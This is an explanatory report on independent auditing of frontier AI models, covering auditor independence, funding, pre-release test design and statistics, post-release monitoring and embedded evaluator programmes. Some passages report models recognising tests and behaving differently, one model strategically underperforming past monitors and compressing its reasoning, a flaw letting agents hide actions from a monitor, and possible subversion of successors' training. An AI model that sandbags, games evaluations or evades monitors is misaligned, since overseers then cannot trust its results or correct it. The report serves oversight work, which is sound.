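This level is for readers who assume that the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. Several independent teams would inspect sites without warning, offer rewards to whistleblowers and rely on tamper-evident records built into the computing hardware. They could detect even fairly small secret training runs, but not a new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in the cryptography. A typical conclusion would be that, even allowing for attempts at evasion, these records show that the company complied with limits on training a model for dangerous abilities.

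Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Some of Brundage's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain business from more auditing. Brundage, the lead author, also co-founded AVERI and describes it in *The Launch of AVERI* as a think tank trying to make such auditing "effective and universal". These ties are a reason to examine the proposal closely, though it is more candid than most about how little the cheaper audits can establish.

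The levels mainly measure how well an audit protects against error and deception about what a company does, so even an AAL-4 auditor who only checked compliance would approve the use of a saturated benchmark. The auditor must also be free to reject the developer's choice of test.

### AEF-1 and the terms of independence

That freedom is one of the conditions in AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), the first standard for independent frontier AI evaluations. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which eight organisations founded in December 2025: Transluce, METR, RAND, AVERI, SecureBio, Princeton HAL, the Collective Intelligence Project and Meridian Labs.

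Under AEF-1, evaluators choose their own methods, including measures, elicitation and success criteria. Their payment can't depend on what they find. They must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer, and the developer must give them enough technical access to assess the characteristics they are evaluating. The standard also covers disclosure of who the evaluators are, what they examined, and any limits on their access or on what they may publish.

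The Forum offers these terms as a baseline for contracts, which developers and evaluators have usually negotiated privately, case by case. The terms bind a developer only if it agrees to them or a regulator adopts them. Brundage and colleagues want independent watchdogs to track which published assessments meet the standard.

The sharpest criticism of AEF-1 concerns conflicts of interest it does not address. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's employment check misses people who recently worked or consulted for the developer, or who have a job offer from it. He objects that the standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but does not expressly forbid control by one, and that an evaluator's donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also argues that no rule about the current contract can remove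 the evaluator's interest in being invited back.

Supporters of auditing share much of this concern. Brundage and colleagues concede that even when an auditor's fee doesn't depend on favourable findings, the auditor may still expect future work or access to depend on them. They would ban lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit and impose waiting periods on people moving between auditors and developers. They make an exception for scarce experts, who could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task soon after leaving a developer. A lead auditor could then become a front for the subcontractor, which is one reason they suggest that lead auditors sign their findings personally.

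The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) is stricter on ownership. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let organisations place evaluators inside them, and the letter's more than 100 signatories say frontier AI companies should not own or govern such organisations, or have other significant business with them. The signatories also want developers to use several of these organisations and let them publish their disagreements, which would make it harder for one friendly evaluator to determine the conclusions.

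### Will auditors go easy on the companies that pay them?

Disclosing a conflict of interest informs readers but does not remove the incentive. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl directs his argument at a proposal from the non-profit Fathom, under which governments would set safety standards and license private verification organisations. Certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits.

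Scholl compares these organisations with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate the bundles. If an agency's employee thought a bundle did not deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. An honest agency would have lost customers at once, while a lenient one faced penalties only years later, and they were never large enough to threaten its survival. Government certification of the agencies did not stop banks from choosing lenient ones.

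Concern for reputation may not be enough to keep auditors strict. Arthur Andersen's clients left it after Enron, but Scholl says governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. He adds that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of only $745,000. Customers may not demand strict audits either, since much of the harm from an unsafe model could fall on other people.

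Banks had a strong reason to shop for top credit ratings, which had immediate commercial value. A voluntary audit is worth less to an AI developer, so the temptation to shop for a favourable one is weaker, but it would grow if a favourable finding also brought legal protection. Brundage and colleagues warn that granting broad protection in return for shallow audits would make matters worse for almost everyone. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, cautions that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

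#### Other ways to pay

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes a more hopeful precedent. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, part of what is now a worldwide system of safety inspection. Koivula and Tlaie also worry about small assessors who depend on one AI company, and cite research finding that such incentives in financial auditing consistently favoured management.

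Insurers could pay for AI audits too. They have a reason to assess risks accurately because they lose money if they underestimate them, but only for risks they have agreed to cover, and some insurers are already trying to exclude AI-related harm. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to help mainly with operational risks from using AI, and less with the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Many of the evaluations discussed here concern those development risks.

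Audits could also be paid for by a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, or businesses that use the models in sensitive work. Brundage and colleagues do not choose between these options because there is little evidence on how well they work, but in January 2026 they called for progress by the end of the year. Under a levy, a developer that could choose its own auditor could still shop for a favorable one, so developers have to give up that choice as well as control of the payment.

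Random assignment would remove the choice of auditor, and reformers proposed it for credit ratings. Scholl objects that it would destroy the competition meant to make private verifiers improve their methods. This is a serious problem for Fathom's plan, which relies on that competition, but a smaller one for a system that funds research into methods separately.

A limit on how much an auditor depends on one client for income is harder to apply. Financial auditing often treats a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. If every client paid the same amount, a firm would need at least ten clients to stay within the 10% limit, or seven to stay within the 15% limit. There are few frontier developers, so a specialist auditor would probably need other work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit.

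#### Accreditation and an auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with a basic qualification and endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity. Unaccredited experts could still contribute under supervision, which would help academics enter the field. A non-profit body would oversee the programme. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to inspect the auditors of listed companies. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with equivalent access, impose fines and withdraw accreditation. Several governments could appoint and remove its board members, many of whom would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

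This answers only part of Scholl's argument. A lenient auditor could face a penalty long before a disaster revealed the mistake, but an overseer can only punish leniency that it has the staff and access to detect. Inspections by the American accounting board have repeatedly found careless work and box-ticking, and financial auditors still depend on their clients.

California passed laws in September 2026 to set standards for verification organisations and create a register of evaluators. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), the legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said evaluators' contracts with the companies they assess could be a conflict of interest. In Europe, the AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators need, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified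 independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

### A small profession facing larger demand

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised non-profits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI safety evaluation. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The UK institute reported more than 100 technical staff and annual funding of £66 million, while its American counterpart had substantially less. Brundage and colleagues judged that the sector could probably provide broad coverage at the lower assurance levels if it drew on academics and larger firms, but could not immediately meet universal demand at the highest level.

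Demand for independent evaluations grew during the year. According to NPR, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document in September that included a voluntary pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Jefferson Public Radio reported that nearly 30 countries supported a joint statement calling for such evaluations.

By Brundage and colleagues' estimate, one AAL-2 audit for each of the six companies would cost about $6 million or more, a fraction of the UK institute's annual budget. Qualified people with no stake in the result are harder to find than the money. Much of the relevant expertise comes from the developers, and former employees of private companies often can't sell their shares quickly, so they may still have a stake.

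## What should an audit check before a model is released?

An auditor often has a few weeks or less to check a model before release. The order of the checks matters because the auditor can't judge a threshold without knowing what the developer wants to claim, and the developer has to set the threshold before seeing the scores.

### Fixing the claim

The auditor should first have the developer write down the claim it wants the evaluation to support, the threat the claim addresses, and the decision that depends on the claim. "The model is safe" is too vague to test. "Without safeguards, the model would not give novices substantial help in making a known biological agent" is better because it specifies who might cause harm, what harm, and under what conditions.

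An audit should take particular care with claims that compare one model with another. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reasons partly by comparison with Claude Fable 5, an earlier model that it had judged to pose very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions). It states that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new concerning alignment properties. An auditor would need to check whether the assessment of Fable 5 was right, and whether Opus 5 is no more capable in the respects that matter. The word "overall" needs the most scrutiny because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, two models can perform similarly on general tests while one improves in a narrow area relevant to a threat.

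The decision also needs a date, which may fall well before the public launch. OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model like Astra from internal use, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

### Registering the rule before the results

The developer should next pre-register how it will run the test and interpret the result. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the plan may include the research questions, test procedure, scoring criteria, planned statistical analysis and format of the expected results. The plan should also specify details that can decide a close result, such as whether a refusal counts as a wrong answer, how many times the model takes the test, and what happens if the result is inconclusive.

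The Forum also concludes that pre-registration "may sometimes be undesirable", because evaluators often discover the flaws in a test only while running it. This is a good argument against a plan that nobody may amend, but a much weaker one against a dated plan with dated amendments, since an auditor can then see whether the developer changed a rule before or after seeing the score, and ask why.

A registered rule can still be bad if, for example, it sets a threshold so high that no current model would reach it. An auditor who disagrees with a threshold should register an alternative at the same time, because knowing the score can bias the auditor too.

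### An example with 33 questions

In a hypothetical example, a developer gives a model a 33-question test of laboratory troubleshooting, with a threshold of 60%. The model answers 20 questions correctly, which is 61%.

The score is just above the threshold, but a test with so few questions measures ability imprecisely. If the 33 questions are a random sample of all the questions the developer might have asked, an auditor can calculate a range of underlying success rates that fit the result. One common method for small tests is the *Wilson interval*. If p is the observed proportion of correct answers, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence), the two ends of the interval are:

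( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) ÷ ( 1 + z²/n )

With p = 20/33 and n = 33, the interval is centered at 59.5% and extends 15.8 percentage points either way, from about 44% to 75%. How this affects the release depends on the developer's rule.

| Rule | Correct answers needed | Verdict on 20 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| The ability is present if the score itself is above 60% | 20 or more | Present |
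| The ability is present only if the whole interval is above 60% | 26 or more | Not shown to be present |
| The ability is absent only if the whole interval is below 60% | 14 or fewer | Not shown to be absent |

The last two verdicts are compatible, and together they mean that any score from 15 to 25 is inconclusive. But two developers could publish the same score and interval and make opposite decisions if each relied on a different one of these verdicts. A developer who adds safeguards only when the whole interval is above the threshold would release this model without them, while one who omits safeguards only when the whole interval is below the threshold would add them.

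Each rule can also lead to a different kind of mistake. If a model's true success rate is 70%, ten points above the threshold, and its answers are independent, a developer who requires the whole interval to be above 60% would miss it about 82% of the time. If the true rate is 50%, a developer who requires the whole interval to be below 60% would fail to clear the model about 76% of the time. If only the score counts, a single answer can change the result, since 19 correct answers would give a score of 58%, below the threshold.

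The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may prefer to send too many models for further assessment, because missing a dangerous ability is worse than running another test. This favours the rule that requires proof that the ability is absent. A developer whose safeguards would block a lot of legitimate research has some reason to prefer the rule that requires proof that the ability is present. The developer can decide which mistake is worse, and therefore which rule to use, before the test. If it waits until it has seen 20 correct answers, it will know which rule allows the release it wants.

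Lengthening the test to 330 questions would narrow the inconclusive range to roughly 55–65%, but a score of 61% would still fall inside it. A good plan therefore specifies in advance what the developer will do if the result is inconclusive, such as running a harder test before release. The interval also accounts only for chance in which questions were on the test, not for a faulty answer key, poor prompting or testing the wrong model.

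### Which model, with which safeguards

Developers often test a *checkpoint*, a snapshot of a model still in training, because waiting for the final version would leave little time for testing. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the release version or something very similar. Some developers are trying to confirm with automated measurements that a model hasn't changed too much since the snapshot, but the Forum considers these techniques unreliable so far.

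A longer testing period can increase the difference between the model tested and the model released. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly during a month of outside testing. An auditor can reduce the problem by studying a snapshot at length and then repeating a short set of tests on the release candidate. The auditor should label every result with the version and date of the model that produced it.

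The auditor should also ask for results with and without the safeguards. The version without them shows what an attacker might obtain by getting round them, but it doesn't always score higher on dangerous tasks. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 did better with its safeguards in place on two chemical and biological tests, perhaps because training a model not to refuse can damage its performance. A developer who tested only the unrestricted version would have underestimated o1 on those tests.

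Last-minute changes to safeguards are harder to check. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed a problem before releasing GPT-5.5, and cited its own external red-teaming campaigns as confirmation that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity method of getting cyberattack help from the model. However, the UK AI Security Institute could not properly run the tests it needed to verify the final version. The campaigns are evidence that the fix worked, but OpenAI organised them. An auditor can prepare for late changes by reserving time at the end to repeat every attack that succeeded earlier, which should take less time than finding the attacks did.

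### Why a low score may not show low ability

Weak elicitation can hide much of a model's ability. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a model that averages 47.3% under standard conditions. Extra *scaffolding* (software that helps a model organise its work and use tools) raises the average to 52.6%. When the testers also allow more computing resources and count the best of five answers instead of the average, the score reaches 63.7%.

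Only the last of these scores would cross a 60% threshold. The last step also changes two things, so nobody can tell how much of the 11-point gain came from each. An auditor should ask for separate results for each change, since an attacker might be able to pay for more computing but not recognise the best of five answers.

Elicitation has no natural limit, because testers can always try another prompt. The Frontier Model Forum suggests matching the effort that a realistic attacker would make, with some allowance for techniques that people discover after release. It also distinguishes three causes of failure: easily fixed problems, such as a poor prompt or a broken tool; limits that some attackers could overcome; and a real lack of ability. Reading a sample of the model's failed attempts is a good way to tell these apart.

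Refusals should be counted separately from other wrong answers. Suppose three of the 13 wrong answers in the 33-question example were refusals. The model then correctly answered 20 of the 30 questions it attempted, or 67%. According to the Frontier Model Forum, even attackers with few resources can get past the refusals of ordinary models, so many of its members' tests use a version with fewer restrictions. An auditor should check whether the developer tested such a version, and whether it counted the remaining refusals as failures.

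#### When a model recognises a test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. It could look safer than it is by underperforming on a test of dangerous ability, or by behaving better than usual on a test of its conduct.

Developers acknowledged this problem in several model reports in 2026. Anthropic tracks how often its models mention that they might be in a test, and Claude Opus 4.6 had better results than the previous model. But thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's caveat that other analysis suggested the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. Thezvi agreed with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting the results much, and predicted that later models would get better at recognising tests while mentioning it less. Anthropic's June report, reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*, described the rates at which Mythos 5 recognised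 tests and reasoned about grading as "significant".

OpenAI's findings on GPT-6 Astra are more worrying for anyone who relies on a low score. According to the summary in Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the model could strategically underperform under adversarial testing in ways that evaded even monitors built to catch this. Its written reasoning was also shorter and more compressed than its predecessor's, which gives monitors less to examine. Testers designed the conditions to provoke underperformance, so the findings don't show that the model held back in the tests behind the release decision, but they make this harder to rule out.

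An auditor can ask the developer how often the model appeared to recognise each test, how the developer measured this, and whether the result changes when the affected attempts are left out. The auditor should also want more than one kind of evidence:

- **The model's full reasoning.** Charnock and colleagues say this can help distinguish refusals and apparent underperformance from the real limit of a model's ability.
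- **Results after further training on the task.** They also recommend letting evaluators train the model on their own data, which can bring out hidden abilities and gives a more reliable upper estimate.
- **Evidence from inside the model.** An evaluator with white-box access may find signs of abilities or intentions that do not appear in the answers.
- **An explanation of unexpected results.** The Frontier Model Forum advises further investigation if a model scores surprisingly low, since the cause could be a faulty test or deliberate underperformance.

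Complete transcripts are also useful for tests of conduct. Apollo Research raised the possibility that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had low rates of deception partly because it recognized tests. Charnock and colleagues think full transcripts and internal reports could help evaluators determine whether this was a reason. If the developer can't supply enough of this evidence, the auditor should narrow the conclusion, perhaps from "the model lacks this ability" to "the model did not show this ability under these conditions."

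### Grading, human baselines and repeat runs

The auditor should re-grade a sample of answers without seeing the original marks, which may be too harsh or too generous. McCaslin and colleagues note that a rigid marking scheme can reject correct answers for using different units, while a lenient one can reward guesswork.

Leaving out disputed answers can also change a model's score. In one of their invented examples, graders exclude 7% of the responses because they cannot agree on them, which would be about two questions on the 33-question test. Excluding two correct answers would lower the score from 61% to 58%, while excluding two wrong ones would raise it to 65%. The developer should therefore decide how to handle disputed answers before it knows which ones they are.

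A threshold based on human performance is only as reliable as the human results. In another of McCaslin and colleagues' invented examples, 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 72%. A model that scored 61% would be below the experts' average, but the developer couldn't claim to have shown that it was worse than they were. The microbiologists in this example average 71% on questions in their own speciality and 58% on others, so whether a model is above or below expert level could depend on which experts answered which questions.

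Once the auditor trusts the grading, it can repeat a sample of the evaluations. The way a developer repairs a faulty result can affect the score, as Anthropic's corrections to its report on Claude Opus 4.6 show. The corrections concern BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. An improved check found more cases where the model had reached answers in ways the test's designers did not intend.

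Anthropic found three more such cases for a single copy of the model. It marked all three wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a set-up in which several copies worked together, it found 11 cases, blocked the leaked material and reran the questions. The system still answered eight correctly, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score by nearly 0.9 points instead of 0.24.

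These differences are tiny, and Anthropic disclosed both methods, but on a 33-question test three answers change the score by about nine percentage points. Before the auditor runs any tests, the auditor and the developer should agree on how to correct faulty items and how large a discrepancy would count as a failed repeat.

### Whether the conclusion follows

An auditor may find every score correct and still reject the developer's conclusion. For example, even a well-chosen bottleneck assessment usually covers one model at a time, but the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that an attacker could combine two models, using each for the steps the other can't do.

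A model report can also claim more than its experiments support. *GPT-6 Astra*, an outside reader's response to OpenAI's report on Astra, argues that several of the report's claims are unjustified, including the claim that the model can't do *steganography* (hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text). It also objects that OpenAI treated some improvements in behaviour as good news when they might be warning signs. This objection would be stronger if the model had recognised the tests as tests. Readers of the published report can't easily find out whether it did, but an auditor can ask which experiment supports each claim and what result would have made the developer withdraw it.

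The developer may also have relevant results that it left out of the report. Charnock and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI formally assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This assurance is better than none, but METR couldn't tell from it how close the two sets of results were or how well OpenAI had run its own tests. An auditor would need the internal reports to judge both.

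#### Recording disagreements

If a model report mentions no disagreements, an auditor can interview the testers separately from the decision-makers to find out whether everyone agreed or nobody asked. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers may separate these roles to protect testers from commercial pressure, but this also makes it more likely that testers' doubts won't reach the decision-makers.

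The auditor and the developer may also disagree with each other. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a formal opportunity to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the auditor's conclusions. One way to support both aims is to keep the auditor's draft and the company's comments on file with the final version, so that later readers can see whether the company corrected a number or persuaded the auditor to soften a judgement.

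### Time for the results to change the decision

These checks can affect the release only if the results arrive well before it and someone has the authority to stop the launch. In a hypothetical schedule from McCaslin and colleagues, the developer finishes testing on 23 December, its safety staff discuss the results from 1 to 15 January, and it releases the model on 25 January. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that a comparison based on automated benchmarks takes days. A bottleneck assessment of a model near a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the testers find something worrying.

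#### The 2025 report on OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days (Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers had only days for o3. People involved said the work had become less thorough, and sources blamed competition with other developers. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had run its most demanding misuse tests, which require custom data and further training, only on older and less capable models. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of finished models.

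OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. No standard requirement exists for matters such as further training, but OpenAI said it follows best practices in these areas and documents them openly.

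Both accounts could be largely true. A shorter testing period doesn't prove that the testing was worse, because automation can speed up benchmarks and a developer can reuse tests it built for an earlier model. But automation helps experts less with investigating a strange result or inventing a test for a new ability. The more serious part of the report is therefore what testers reportedly left out, and an auditor should ask about that as well as how long the testing took.

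#### Time and access in 2026

A year later, outside evaluators were still short of time. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic launched on 5 February 2026. According to Anthropic's explanation, which the blogger miclchen quotes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, Apollo expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time to develop. For comparison, Google had given outside testers "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024.

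The European Union's code of practice says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can use existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that fail. Apollo's experience closely matches this description.

Outside evaluators sometimes get no access to a model before its release. Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision caused concern within the government and the institute, which had worked with Anthropic before. But in the same month, Futurum Group found results from both the UK institute and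 Apollo in OpenAI's report on Astra. Because access under voluntary arrangements can change from one release to the next, an auditor should get the dates, model versions and right to publish in writing before work begins.

If there still isn't enough time, the auditor can limit its conclusion to what it checked, or decline to give one, as Apollo did. The developer can also delay the launch or begin with a limited release. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who add precautionary safeguards and continue their assessments while only a few users have access. It cautions that the option to withdraw a model helps mainly with risks that grow gradually, and much less with those that could cause sudden, severe harm.

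## What should an audit check while a model is in use?

Even if a developer draws the right conclusion from a sound pre-release evaluation, it may be relying on an outdated conclusion a few months later. The evaluation covered one version of the model with particular safeguards and tools, and it assumed particular users. Any of these can change after release.

### How a conclusion expires

Developers update their models often, and each update can invalidate an earlier evaluation result. In an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI reassessed its models, found that neither reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement, and applied the same safeguards as in the original system card. An auditor would want to check the safeguards as well as the threshold result, because a filter that worked on the old model may catch fewer of the new model's harmful answers.

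Safeguards can also weaken when the developer changes nothing. If attackers discover and share a new way past a filter, an earlier finding that the filter blocks most attacks is out of date.

An audit should also check the scaffolding around a model. OpenAI, which calls it the "harness", notes that it can change how a system tracks information and recovers from mistakes. Two products built on the same model can therefore perform differently on the same test.

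Changes in how people use a model are the hardest to notice. In the August update, OpenAI ran its safety evaluations, such as those on mental health, at the lowest reasoning settings available to users, because these settings account for the vast majority of use. It tested capabilities at the highest setting to find their upper limit. Both choices are sensible, but if most users moved to a higher setting, the safety results would describe only a minority of conversations. An auditor can check for this by asking for regular figures on how much each setting is used.

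### Matching the checks to the rate of change

Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check according to how quickly its subject changes. Repeating every evaluation after every change would be slow and expensive, but an annual audit could leave a false conclusion in place for months. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture in depth at intervals, since these change slowly. A new release or a serious incident would trigger its own review. Automated monitoring would run continuously on anything that can change overnight, such as the system's configuration or its responses to outside software.

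Auditors would also have to state the conditions on which each conclusion depends. For example, the conclusion that a model does not give novices substantial help with known biological agents might depend on four conditions:

- Users receive the version that the developer tested.
- The filter on biology questions is on for every customer.
- The model has no tools beyond those in the test.
- Nobody has found a reliable way past the filter.

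Brundage and colleagues want a finding to be "automatically deprecated" when a key assumption no longer holds. The auditor would withdraw support for the finding without having to prove that it had become false, and the developer would need new evidence to restore that support. Without such a rule, a finding could remain in force just because nobody had tested it again.

METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report about the danger of models automating research and development. METR tied its opinions to particular versions of the text and promised a further review if Anthropic made changes that materially affected those opinions. The section's argument covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, so METR's opinions don't apply to more capable ones.

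Automatically withdrawing conclusions can cause trouble if the monitoring is unreliable. Suppose a weekly test has a 5% chance of signalling a change when nothing has changed. Over a year, it would give between two and three false alarms on average, with a 93% chance of at least one. If every alarm led to a withdrawal, people would soon stop taking withdrawals seriously. If the auditor repeats the test after each alarm and acts only on a second one, the average falls to about one false alarm every eight years, provided the errors are independent.

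Monitoring can also miss a gradual change. Ten updates that each raise a model's score by 1.5 percentage points would add 15 points in total, but each update might look unimportant on its own. The auditor should therefore compare each new version with both the previous version and the one originally evaluated.

### When is a change material?

A *material change* is one large enough to require a new evaluation. New releases and serious incidents clearly qualify, but there is no consensus on which smaller changes do. A developer could measure the size of a change, for instance by the amount of further training. This is easy to check, but it would miss a new tool, which may require no training. The developer could instead ask whether the change would alter the evaluation's result. This is more relevant, but nobody can answer it with confidence without running at least part of the evaluation.

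Suppose a developer tests whether a model can break into a practice computer network. The task has five steps, and the model has a 60% chance of getting each one right. It can write commands but can't run them, so it has one attempt at each step and completes the task 8% of the time (0.6⁵). This is below the developer's 20% threshold, so the developer concludes that the model lacks the ability.

Three months after release, the developer adds a tool that runs the model's commands and returns any error messages. The model can now try each step up to three times. Its chance of getting a step right rises to 94% (1 − 0.4³), and its chance of completing the task rises to 72%, even though the model has not changed.

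This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. In practice, a model that doesn't understand a step may fail it three times for the same reason, so the real gain would probably be smaller. But the model would still cross the threshold if the tool raised its success on each step from 60% to only 73%.

An auditor could handle the new tool as follows:

1. **Withdraw the conclusions that depended on its absence.** The conclusion about hacking lapses. A conclusion from a multiple-choice virology test probably doesn't, because running commands would be little help with the questions. The same change can be material for one conclusion and immaterial for another.
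2. **Repeat a small part of the test with the tool.** The sample should favour tasks where the tool is likely to help most. If the score stays well below 20%, the auditor can restore the conclusion and add the tool to its conditions. Otherwise the developer needs to run the full evaluation again.
3. **Test the safeguards again.** A filter that reads only what users type would miss harmful instructions that reach the model through the tool.

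Ideally, the developer would do all this before giving the tool to every user. The two sides can also agree before release on which changes will trigger the short test, such as any new tool, further training or loosened filter. They don't have to settle which changes are material, because the short test will show whether they need a longer one.

### Checking that users get the tested model

An auditor also needs to look for changes that the developer hasn't announced or noticed. One check uses a *cryptographic hash*, a short code calculated from the model's file. Almost any change to the file produces a different code. The auditor can record the code during the pre-deployment audit and later compare it with the code for the file on the developer's servers.

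Matching codes show that the two files are identical, but they don't cover the developer's standing instructions to the model, its tools or its filters, so the auditor needs separate records for those. If the developer's staff supply the codes, the auditor also has to trust that the codes come from the files in use.

The auditor can rely less on the developer by sending the same questions to the tested version and the public service and comparing many answers. It should use ordinary customer accounts, since a developer that recognised the auditor's account could give it the tested version and everyone else a different one. The auditor can also check the filters by repeating attacks that the filters blocked before release.

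This method can miss a version that only some users receive. Companies may test a new version on a small share of requests or send some requests to a cheaper model. If a company sends 2% of requests, chosen at random, to an untested version, an auditor who makes 50 requests has a 36% chance of never reaching it. The auditor would need about 150 requests for a 95% chance of reaching it at least once, and would still have to recognise that the answer came from a different model. The company's records of where it sends requests would be more reliable evidence, but the auditor needs inside access to see them.

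### Models in use inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. For example, a misaligned model inside a company might tamper with its successor's training. Apollo adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where staff use it.

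An auditor needs to compare the system in use with the one that was tested. This is harder for models used inside the company, because staff may use several unfinished versions at once, connect them to code and data that customers can't reach, and turn off safeguards for research. The auditor can start with a list of every version in use, with its tools, its permissions and the evaluation that is supposed to cover it.

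Because internal systems change quickly, an audit should state the period its conclusion covers. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. METR stated that its assessment covered 16 February to 16 March, so it would not cover a model that staff began using on 17 March.

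A later pilot at OpenAI shows how quickly findings can become outdated. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, each sent one researcher to study OpenAI's internal monitoring system. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide their actions from the monitor. The researchers assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it, and described their findings publicly three months later. By then, OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, so the public had only OpenAI's word on the updated system. Auditors of a system in use should return to check such repairs.

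### METR's team at Anthropic

*Embedded evaluators*, who work inside a developer with access to some of its internal systems and staff, can follow changes as they happen. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given a six-person team from METR this kind of access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the team has company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

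Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Excluding architecture could matter most to an auditor. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, an auditor might need to know a model's architecture to judge how much of its reasoning appears in its written output.

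METR has the highest of three tiers of access, and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that it was the only evaluator at that level. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, though Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio broader rights afterwards. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval.

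Infobae also lists four conditions that Anthropic thinks outside evaluators should meet: expertise, financial and operational independence from the developer, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. Accenture, the consulting company that Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator, fits these conditions poorly. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter would rule out an evaluator with such a commercial relationship. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding.

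### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire. The first phase focuses on models during training and internal use, and each organisation has a different task.

#### Apollo Research

Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for *subversion*, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that OpenAI wants Apollo to assess in two stages:

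1. OpenAI's training gave models no incentive to attempt subversion.
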